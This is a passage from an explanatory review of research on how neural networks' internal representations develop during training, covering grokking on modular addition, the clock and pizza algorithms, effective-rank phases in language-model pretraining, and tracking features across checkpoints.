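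To explain how order leads to generalization, Liu and colleagues used a simpler network and ordinary addition, without the wrap-around. This network adds the two embeddings, and a decoder turns the sum into an answer. If $E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$, the four embeddings form a parallelogram, and the decoder receives the same vector for $5+9$ as for $6+8$. A network that has learned that $6+8=14$ will therefore also answer 14 for $5+9$, even if that pair was not in the training set. The *representation quality index* is the share of all possible parallelograms with $i+j=m+n$ that the embeddings form. It is 1 for embeddings evenly spaced along a line and almost always 0 for random ones. Liu and colleagues used the parallelograms to predict the network's accuracy, and their predictions agreed well with the measured accuracy across training sets of different sizes.

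They also modelled how the order develops, using a simplified loss that leaves out the decoder:

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P}\frac{|E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n|^2}{\sum_k |E_k|^2},$$

where $P$ contains the parallelograms that the training pairs require. Under this loss, deviations from the ordered arrangement shrink exponentially along fixed directions, much as errors do in the linear models that Mao and colleagues analysed. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that about 40 percent of all pairs are needed to force the embeddings onto an evenly spaced line. Trained networks showed a sharp change near the same fraction.

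The index does not work for the circle, however. On a clock face, 10 and 3 have the same total as 6 and 7, but their embeddings have different sums. Distinct pairs of points on a circle have equal sums only when each pair consists of opposite points, and those sums are all zero. These parallelograms are useless, since $1+7$ and $2+8$ have different answers. A perfect circle therefore scores 0, even though networks that generalize arrange their embeddings this way. Liu and colleagues concede that a decoder may treat different sums as equivalent and that a broader index would need a distance that reflects this. For modular addition, their evidence is therefore when the circle appears rather than the index.

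With strong dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps without grokking, so the delay is not inherent to the task either.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out what a network can do with such a circle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w=2\pi k/p$ and place the number $a$ at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which the network can do with products of sines and cosines:

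$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

Each candidate answer $c$ receives a score, or logit, of

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc,$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

On the clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, or $(0.5, -0.87)$, and 3 is at 90 degrees, or $(0, 1)$. The identities give a cosine of $0.5\cdot 0-(-0.87)\cdot 1=0.87$ and a sine of $(-0.87)\cdot 0+0.5\cdot 1=0.5$. This point is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. Candidate 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and candidate 7 on the opposite side gets $-1$.

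With 113 numbers and $k=1$, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's score of 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied combines the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle for frequency 52, consecutive numbers are almost opposite each other. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, while the answer one higher scores about $-2$.

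The sum of these five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits. Better evidence comes from changing the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. Removing the ten directions in the hidden layer that feed the sines and cosines into the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another, also rely on a few frequencies for this task.

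### What happens before test accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, so they could look for them at earlier checkpoints. Their *restricted loss* is computed using only the parts of the logits at the five key frequencies, so it falls as the general procedure improves. Their *excluded loss* is computed on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed, so it is low when memorization is enough to answer those pairs.

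| Phase | Updates | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from recalling the answers to the training pairs to computing them by adding angles, while the ordinary training and test losses barely change. Performance on new pairs improves suddenly only during cleanup, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorized solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorized solution, which adds noise that hides the general solution until cleanup. This explanation fits the finding that the networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization.

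For about 8,000 updates, the network's hidden computation changed while its answers to the training pairs stayed the same. In a prediction space built from those pairs, the training path would have nearly ended before the network learned to add.

Calculating either progress measure requires the key frequencies of the finished network. The measures can show in hindsight that the network was making progress, but Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the test loss will drop. The random starting weights may influence which frequencies the network ends up using. Liu and colleagues found traces of the later structure in the embeddings before training, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which components succeed because they happened to start out well.

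### Two ways to use the same circle

A network can learn circular embeddings without adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which mixes information from different positions in the input using weights that depend on that input. The other had constant attention, which added the information from both numbers before the next layer. Both kinds usually learned circular embeddings and could answer every pair correctly. They concluded that the networks with ordinary attention multiplied sines and cosines, as Nanda and colleagues had described. They named this the *clock* algorithm and the procedure in the other networks the *pizza* algorithm.

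The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two embeddings. On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies 15 degrees from the zero direction, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies at 195 degrees and a distance of 0.97. The two midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every answer has its own line, and the regions closest to these lines look like slices of pizza.

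Doubling the angle of each midpoint merges the two halves of the line, since 15 and 195 degrees become 30 and 390 degrees, which are the same direction. A network can do this without multiplying, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. It can build absolute values from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The two algorithms give the logits

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

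The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance is zero for exact opposites such as 1 and 7, so the algorithm can't determine their sum. With an odd $p$ there are no exact opposites, but some pairs come close. Several circles with different frequencies compensate, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

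The formulas suggest several tests. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the same small change to either one has the same effect on the logits. *Gradient symmetricity* measures this similarity as the average cosine between the gradients for the two embeddings. It was 99 percent in the example with constant attention and 33 percent in the one with ordinary attention. *Distance irrelevance* is near 0 if the score of the correct answer depends only on the difference between the two numbers, and near 1 if the difference doesn't matter. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

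Zhong and colleagues also cut the embeddings down to a few circles. With three circles left, the network with ordinary attention still answered everything correctly, but the network with constant attention fell to 91 percent accuracy. With one circle left, it fell to 33 percent and failed completely for certain differences between the numbers being added. The pizza formula then explained 99 percent of the variance in its logits, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula.

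Architecture influences which algorithm appears but does not determine it. When the researchers continuously increased the strength of attention, networks moved from the pizza algorithm to the clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. After several tries, they found the pizza algorithm in a very wide transformer with full attention. The algorithm may also change during a single run. In a network with ordinary attention, they saw a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared.

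Circles were less common than the two names suggest. By a strict test, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, and the share was 6 to 12 percent for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others may still contain circles, because principal component analysis can mix two circles of equal size into a more complicated curve.

### One algorithm after all?

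Two later studies by overlapping groups dispute that the clock and the pizza are fundamentally different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors like 7 and 13, but a unit tuned to one frequency responds only to numbers close together on its circle, so it narrows the possibilities as a remainder does. Several frequencies together leave one number.

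McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a clear lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that six random frequencies have at least a 90 percent chance of producing a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. The number of learned frequencies also grew logarithmically with the modulus in clocks, pizzas and fully connected networks.

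This claim is compatible with the earlier one. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can compute the features, and they compare this to two programs that perform the same search with different data structures. Their abstract algorithm doesn't specify whether a network multiplies sines and cosines or finds a midpoint.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur in practice. Their argument concerns the values that units in the first hidden layer receive before the ReLU, which are well approximated by

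$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\psi).$$

The phases $\varphi$ and $\psi$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ activate the unit most. If the two phases are equal in every unit of a given frequency, the inputs form a disc in the space of these units, as the midpoints do in the pizza algorithm. If the phases vary independently, the inputs form a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs would lie on a circle.

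The researchers downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and found a disc, with two directions explaining more than 99 percent of the variance for one of its frequencies. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair $(a,b)$ activated each unit most. The distributions for constant and ordinary attention were only 0.034 apart, on a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 from the distribution for the design that places the embeddings side by side instead of adding them. In that design, the inputs form a torus.

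The formula for the units also explains how a network can look like a clock from the outside without multiplying anything in its attention layer. If the phases are equal, the unit's input becomes

$$2\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big),$$

which vanishes for opposite numbers, as in the pizza. Now suppose the layer has units with every combination of phases. Every pair of numbers then produces the same collection of values, only spread differently over the units. No pair is weaker than another, and suitable output weights give exactly the clock formula. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two tests mainly detect whether the phases match. On this view, clock and pizza are the ends of a range. An exact clock would have an average gradient symmetricity of 0, so even Zhong and colleagues' typical clock, at 33 percent, was partly pizza-like.

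The argument for a single algorithm has weak points, though. Networks with constant and ordinary attention differed by 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, which the paper's appendix calls a very strong difference. The appendix also concludes that both kinds are far from simply adding vectors, while the main text treats them as nearly the same as a network that simply adds vectors. Some units in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term that depends on $a+b$, as one would expect if attention did part of the multiplication.

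The outputs differ too. If a network followed the pizza formula exactly, a pure cosine of $w(a+b)$ could explain at most 81 percent of the variance in the signals that its hidden layer sends to the output. Nanda and colleagues measured 93 to 98 percent in their network, so it did not follow that formula exactly, whatever produced the cosine. The present evidence fits a range of networks with more or less closely matched phases better than it fits two separate types. However, removing some of the circles still causes different errors in networks at different points on that range.

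### What the circle fixes and what it leaves open

If the inputs are the numbers themselves and the embeddings lie on one circle, the Gram matrix has entries

$$G_{ab}=\cos w(a-b).$$

The similarity of two numbers depends only on their difference. This matches addition, where adding 1 moves every number by the same step. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives the expected arrangement from the symmetry of the task. For multiplication modulo a prime, it relies on the fact that repeatedly multiplying by a suitable number reaches every number except 0. Modulo 7, starting from 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. When the numbers are placed around a circle in this order, multiplying them all by the same nonzero number rotates the circle. The order of the embeddings can therefore indicate whether a network has learned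 to add or to multiply.

The geometry of the embeddings does not show how the network computes the answer. A network that uses the clock algorithm and one that uses the pizza algorithm can have identical embeddings if their frequencies match, which puts them at an Angular CKA distance of 0. Telling the two apart took analysis of gradients and output scores, as well as changes to the embeddings.

A large distance can be just as misleading. The Gram matrices of circles with different frequencies are orthogonal, so two clocks that share no frequency have embeddings 90 degrees apart, the maximum, even though they run the same algorithm. If each network used five of the 56 possible frequencies modulo 113, chosen at random, about 61 percent of pairs would share none. Two such networks with one frequency in common and all circles equally strong would still be 78 degrees apart. McCracken and colleagues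 compare units with different frequencies by renumbering the inputs so that every unit has frequency 1, but angular CKA makes no such adjustment.

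## The rank and spectrum of language models during pretraining

In a network that adds numbers modulo 113, researchers know which frequencies to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model trained on trillions of words, so studies of large models often simply measure how many directions a layer's activations vary in and how evenly the variance is spread over them. This reduces a training path to one number per checkpoint. The number is quick to compute and easy to plot, but two checkpoints with the same number can lie far apart in representation space.

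### Counting directions

The covariance matrix of a layer's units has perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along one of them. The list of eigenvalues is the layer's spectrum. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the variance shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

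If four directions each hold a quarter of the variance, the entropy is $\ln 4$ and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective rank is about 2.6.

In language models the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power of their position in the list, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is the second common measure. A steeper decay means a lower effective rank. With four directions, for example, the effective rank is 3.5 when $\alpha=1$ and 2.4 when $\alpha=2$.

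Several other counts go by similar names, and they disagree even on the small example:

| Measure | Value for shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Effective rank from variance shares | 2.6 |
| Effective rank from singular values (square roots of the variances) | 3.6 |
| Participation ratio, $1/\sum p_i^2$ | 1.9 |
| Stable rank, total variance divided by the largest | 1.4 |

### Collapse, expansion and compression

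*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first of these measures and $\alpha$ through the checkpoints of two public model families. The Pythia models had 160 million to 12 billion weights. The OLMo-2 models had 1 billion and 7 billion weights and were trained on about 4 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and recorded the last layer's activations for the last token of each text.

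The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. Li and colleagues call these three phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking".

The initial collapse happened while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. At step 1,000, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model produced repetitive text that ignored the context. The rank then grew two- to threefold before the variance concentrated again along the leading directions. Intermediate layers went through the same phases, and changing the number, length or source of the texts made little difference. Late in its training, the larger OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression, so there may be more than three phases.

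Other measurements partly agree with those of Li and colleagues. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses a different measure of dimension on Pythia-1.4B and finds the same drop, recovery and late decline. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), effective rank rises and then falls in a separate pretraining run. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) estimates how much information the representations hold about inputs and outputs, and also finds expansion followed by compression. But by that measure, a model with 1 billion weights never comes close to optimal compression, while Li and colleagues saw all three phases even in smaller models.

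### Abilities that change along with the rank

To connect the phases with behaviour, Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models with an *∞-gram* model, which predicts each next token by finding the longest preceding sequence that also occurs in the training data and counting what followed it there. On factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset, 89 percent of the sequences it used were at most five tokens long. The researchers measured memorization as the rank correlation between the probabilities that a Pythia model and the ∞-gram model gave to the answers. This correlation rose during expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

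Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low until memorization levelled off, and most of the improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics while the rank rises and learn to use longer contexts while it falls. The TriviaQA result is weak evidence for the claim about longer contexts, because answering trivia questions also depends on how many facts a model has learned.

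Across the checkpoints of each model, SciQ accuracy correlated with effective rank at −0.62 to −0.89. The reported p-values overstate the reliability of this result because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, and any two quantities that drift during training will correlate. Each coefficient also combines phases with opposite trends, since rank and accuracy rise together during expansion.

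Comparing separate training runs avoids that problem. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, 2026) trained 108 small language models with different batch sizes, learning rates, amounts of data and weight decay. They mainly studied the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last layer's activations into a score for each token. The best models often had a high rank, but some models with a loss near 5 had ranks from 40 to 80 percent of the maximum. Larger batches consistently raised the rank, while the loss improved only up to a certain batch size and then got worse. The last-token activations, which Li and colleagues used, varied little between training setups and did not explain the differences in performance.

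Across trained image networks, the relationship between rank and performance can have the opposite sign. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 ImageNet classifiers and found that those with a higher participation ratio in the final representation were more accurate ($r=0.50$, or 0.67 after accounting for model size). A low rank therefore doesn't by itself indicate a good model, even though rank may fall as a model improves within one training run.

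### Removing directions from a trained model

Li and colleagues also performed an ablation, in which they removed some directions of the activations and measured SciQ accuracy again.

| | Original | Without the top 10 directions | With only the top 10 | With only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

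Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent accuracy. The paper presents the result as evidence that the models need the full spectrum, but they evidently don't need the top of it, since removing even the top 50 directions changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

This fits poorly with the idea that compression helps by packing useful information into the dominant directions. Most of what the models need for SciQ lies in the many directions that each carry little variance. The two halves of the test are unequal, however, since removing ten directions leaves nearly all of the layer intact, while keeping only ten discards nearly all of it. The ablation gives one set of results per model, so it can't connect an ability with a phase of training. Li and colleagues describe their evidence for that connection as primarily correlational.

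### Why the rank might fall

The strongest causal evidence concerns the phases themselves. Li and colleagues built a model in which the representation is a linear function of the input and a matrix of output weights turns it into class scores. If the two matrices start out balanced, their singular values $s_i$ remain equal during training and change at the rate

$$\dot s_i = \eta\, g_i\, s_i ,$$

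up to a sign, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ measures how well the current prediction errors line up with direction $i$. Frequent classes produce most of the error at first, so the model separates them early.

In simulations of this model, all three phases appeared when some classes were more frequent than others and the representation had too few dimensions for the number of classes. Language models meet both conditions, because word frequencies are very unequal and the vocabulary is much larger than a layer's width. In the simulations, any one of three changes removed the final compression: making the classes equally frequent, giving four classes three dimensions (enough to separate them), or replacing the cross-entropy loss with squared error.

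Proportional growth alone doesn't lower the rank, though Li and colleagues emphasize that large directions grow faster. If $g_i$ is the same for two directions with singular values 2 and 1, both grow by the same percentage, so their shares of the variance stay at 80 and 20 percent. Compression requires errors that line up better with the dominant direction, which the toy model produces only under certain conditions.

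Weight decay can also lower the rank of a weight matrix without any learning. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracked the effective rank of a weight matrix in a transformer during grokking. As weight decay shrank the random initial weights, the rank fell to about 60 percent of its starting value whether or not the network later generalized. A second, sharp drop followed the start of generalization. In a simpler network, the corresponding drop was 10.5 percent, compared with 1.1 percent when the labels were random and the network could only memorize them. In these networks, the drop that accompanied generalization came too late to have started it.

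### Changes after pretraining

Developers usually continue training a language model after pretraining to make it useful as an assistant. Li and colleagues followed three such stages in Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example responses, raised the effective rank.
- Direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raised it further.
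- Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered it.

After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition maths problems than its starting version when each had 16 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, the starting version solved more. Li and colleagues suggest that a lower rank reduces the variety of solutions. They did not change the rank separately from the training, so the same rewards could have caused both the lower rank and the smaller variety.

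Fine-tuning does not always raise the rank either. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning on mathematics lowered the rank in one band of layers, and that the pattern depended on the training objective. The initial weights also matter. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), models learned to predict time series. Those that started from random weights went through a collapse in nearly all layers, while those already trained on language avoided it, losing rank in early and late layers and gaining it in the middle.

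### Three courses of rank in smaller networks

Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, studied rank over training in 4,084 small networks that learned to imitate a random linear map from 32 examples. At each recorded epoch (one pass through the data), they took the lowest stable rank across layers. They sorted the runs into three groups: persistently high, where this value stayed above 1.5; collapse and recovery, where it fell to 1.5 or below and later rose above 1.5; and persistently low. They counted the most extreme low-rank runs separately as rank-one collapse, in which practically all activations stay on a single line.

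The table gives the share of each course by architecture. The "persistently low" shares and the recovery share for deep linear networks are calculated from the published totals. Plain networks lack the additive connections of residual networks, and deep linear networks also lack any nonlinearity.

| | Residual | Plain | Deep linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently high | 54.5% | 32.3% | 21.4% |
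| Collapse and recovery | 5.3% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Persistently low | 31.7% | 20.2% | 13.9% |
| Rank-one collapse | 8.5% | 43.6% | 60.3% |

Rank-one collapse is hardly a path, because every collapsed network in the main set of experiments, which Gowda and Mittal repeated with three random seeds, had already reached that state at the first recorded epoch, after a single update. Half of the networks in that set started with rank-one weights, and 54 percent of those collapsed, compared with 29 percent of the networks with ordinary starting weights. The collapsed networks failed to leave a bad starting state, and the percentages in the table depend on how many networks the researchers started with rank-one weights.

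Training loss fell below 0.001 in 83 percent of networks whose rank recovered, compared with 35 percent of those with persistently high rank, 41 percent of those with persistently low rank and 1 percent of those that collapsed to rank one. This comparison uses the final rank to define the groups. Gowda and Mittal still found a gap when they grouped runs using only the first quarter of training, with 36 percent of recovering runs and 5 percent of stuck ones later succeeding, but they did not adjust for differences in architecture or optimizer.

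Collapse followed a similar pattern in networks that classified CIFAR-10 images. None of the six ResNets or the 24 vision transformers with residual connections collapsed. Two of the 24 transformers without residual connections collapsed, as did 41 of 192 plain convolutional networks, and all 43 did no better than guessing. But the 18 plain convolutional networks whose rank stayed high also failed, because their gradients had vanished and they learned nothing.

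*Collapse* means something more extreme here than in the study of language models, where it was a temporary fall from a high rank. None of the three courses includes late compression, either. One convolutional network that reached 90 percent accuracy counts as persistently low because its stable rank never exceeded 1.5 in the narrowest layer. But its lowest effective rank rose from 13.5 after the first epoch to 19.8 at epoch 50, then fell to 10.4 by epoch 300. This resembles expansion and compression, although its average effective rank over all layers fell almost continuously, from 166 to 33. Unequal class frequencies can't explain the decline, because the CIFAR-10 classes are equally frequent.

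Raising the rank of a collapsed network may be difficult. *Force without transmission* (2026) induced a collapse in small language models and reported that none of the extra losses it applied to the representation reversed it.

### Stages from the shape of the loss

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided training into stages without measuring activations at all. They measured how many ways there are to change the weights slightly without increasing the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above a minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

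$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the *local learning coefficient*. For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the second weight has no effect and the loss is just $w_1^2$, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. A lower coefficient means more freedom to change the weights, which Hoogland and colleagues call degeneracy.

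They estimated the coefficient by taking small random steps around each checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rose. Wherever the curve levelled off, they marked a stage boundary. In a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, the stages matched changes they could identify separately:

| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens and uses token positions |
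| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token develop; the coefficient falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The order resembles the one Li and colleagues describe, in which short sequences come before longer context. Whether the boundaries coincide is unknown, because neither study measured both quantities on the same run. Step numbers from a 3-million-weight model can't be matched with those from models that are at least fifty times as large and were trained differently. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* places a boundary for Pythia-1.4B between steps 256 and 512, but derives it from a third quantity.

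There are reasons to expect the coefficient and the effective rank to follow different curves. The coefficient falls for about 2,000 steps, before the induction heads are complete, whereas Li and colleagues associate falling rank with a long period of improvement. The two measures also respond to different changes. Suppose a layer has one unit for size and one for colour, and the output starts to use the colour unit. More weights now affect the loss, so the coefficient can rise, while the effective rank stays at 2. Computing both measures on the same checkpoints would show whether the curves differ. Hoogland and colleagues caution that the coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and that they have not established a causal link between degeneracy and what the model learns.

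### Identical spectra, different features

Any centred activation matrix can be written as $X_c = USV^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ contains the singular values, $U$ records how the inputs are arranged along each direction, and $V$ records which units make up that direction. The Gram matrix keeps $U$ and $S$, and the covariance state that Krishnagopal used keeps $S$ and $V$. A spectrum keeps only $S$, so it doesn't show how the inputs are arranged or which units make up each direction.

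In the four pictures of squares, a layer with units for size and colour encodes something different from a layer with units for size and the combination of size and colour. But if all the units are equally strong, both layers have two equal eigenvalues and an effective rank of 2. Kulkarni and colleagues also point out that effective rank can't distinguish between spatial arrangements with the same spectrum.

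Conversely, the spectrum can change while the encoded features stay the same. If the size unit becomes twice as strong as the colour unit, the variance shares become 0.8 and 0.2 and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.65, although both properties are still fully readable. In a layer with four equally strong directions, the effective rank falls from 4 to 2.6 if the variance along one direction grows sevenfold while the others stay the same. So "compression" in a plot of effective rank may mean that a model has discarded something, or only that one direction has grown.

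The spectrum doesn't identify the features, which is occasionally an advantage. Two networks that add numbers using five equally strong circles have the same spectrum, with ten equal eigenvalues, even if they share no frequency. But a circle that orders the numbers for addition also has the same spectrum as one that orders them for multiplication.

A layer's spectrum limits how much the layer can represent. An effective rank of 2.6, for example, requires at least three directions. When the effective rank of a language model's activations doubles during expansion, the activations have spread over more directions, but the added directions could reflect grammar, names or punctuation. Finding out which requires following individual features.

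## Following individual features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Most studies of learned features examine only the finished network. Naomi Saphra, who researches how language models train, criticized this practice in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 article in The Gradient. She compares it to biology before Darwin. For centuries, Europeans thought a cuckoo's egg in another bird's nest gave the host a chance to show hospitality, and only the study of evolution revealed that the host was being tricked. Explanations of trained networks can be as appealing and wrong as that one. A unit that responds only to cats may look essential even if it is left over from early training.

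The simplest objection to studying a feature's history is that behaviour depends only on the final weights, and anyone who wants to know whether a unit matters can switch it off. Saphra agrees that causal claims need interventions and that some simple claims need no history. But in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she points out that a unit may interact strongly with the rest of the network, so that switching it off does damage unrelated to its supposed role. If a structure produces an ability, the two should arise together during training.

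One of her examples is weaker than it looks. When researchers prevented image classifiers from developing units that respond to a single class, performance improved. Networks can therefore do without such units, but a network that has them may still use them.

Saphra and her co-authors found that text classifiers trained from different random seeds formed clusters that generalized differently. Nobody could have told from the final weights whether these clusters were separate destinations or one was an earlier stage of the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it over time, though some models did move to the cluster that generalized better. To ask similar questions about features, one needs a training path with named axes.

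### Axes chosen in advance

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, obtained such axes by making their own data. Their *concept space* has one axis for each property they varied, such as colour or size. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to draw circles from a list of numbers describing the requested image. The training set had 2,048 small images of each of three kinds: large red, large blue and small red circles. At each checkpoint, they requested small blue circles, which were not in the training set, and used classifiers to judge the results. The share of images with the right colour gives one coordinate, and the share with the right size gives the other. This path therefore runs through the network's outputs, as in prediction space, not through a hidden layer.

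The speed of learning depends on how strongly a property shows in the images. If $\mathcal G$ turns a list of properties $z$ into an image, the *concept signal* of property $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right| ,$$

the amount by which the image changes when that property changes. Doubling the contrast between red and blue doubles the signal for colour. It also makes the wrong colour more costly, since the training loss is a squared error. When Park and colleagues increased the contrast or the difference in size, the networks learned that property in fewer steps.

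When size had the stronger signal, the networks at first generated small red circles when prompted for small blue ones. Their path through concept space headed towards the corner for small red circles, then turned sharply towards the correct one. Park and colleagues reproduce these curves with an equation whose target slides from the wrong corner to the right one at a set time. They assume this change of target, so the equation describes the turn but does not explain it.

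They explain the turn as the moment when the network becomes able to vary colour and size independently, even if it doesn't yet do so on request. They tested this in five runs with three ways of asking:

- With the ordinary request, some runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and others never did.
- Adding the component for "blue" to the network's internal encoding of the request worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.
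- Exaggerating the requested colour, for example from 60 to 70 percent blue and from 40 to 30 percent red and green, also worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

The path turned at about the same time. Before then, none of the ways of asking worked, so the pushes towards blue can't have supplied the whole ability. Park and colleagues also took the part of the final checkpoint that encodes the request and put it into earlier checkpoints. In runs that eventually responded to ordinary requests, this worked from about the time of the turn too. By then, the rest of the network could apparently draw the circles, and later training mainly connected the request to that ability.

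Whether this counts as a hidden capability depends partly on the definition. Park and colleagues count a capability as present if any method can produce the image, including changes to internal activations that no user could make. The change may also be less sudden than it looks. A classifier has to label a purple circle either red or blue, so a gradual change in colour can appear as a jump in accuracy.

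The result was more extreme with photographs of celebrities. A network trained on no images of women with hats still didn't produce them when prompted after two million steps, but interventions on its internal activity produced them from about 500,000 steps. Most of the evidence comes from simple drawings, however, in which colour and size can be set independently. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational.

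Language models show a related delay. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000, the model's output weights favoured "is", but the final checkpoint's output weights, applied to the same hidden activations, favoured "are". They also found that a linear probe could recover whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's answers reflected it.

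In small models, raising only the learning rate of the output weights closed this gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss. When an ability appears in the output can therefore depend on the last matrix in the network. But a probe trained on labels can find information that the model does not yet use, so the ability did not necessarily begin when the probe first found that information.

### Axes from a dictionary

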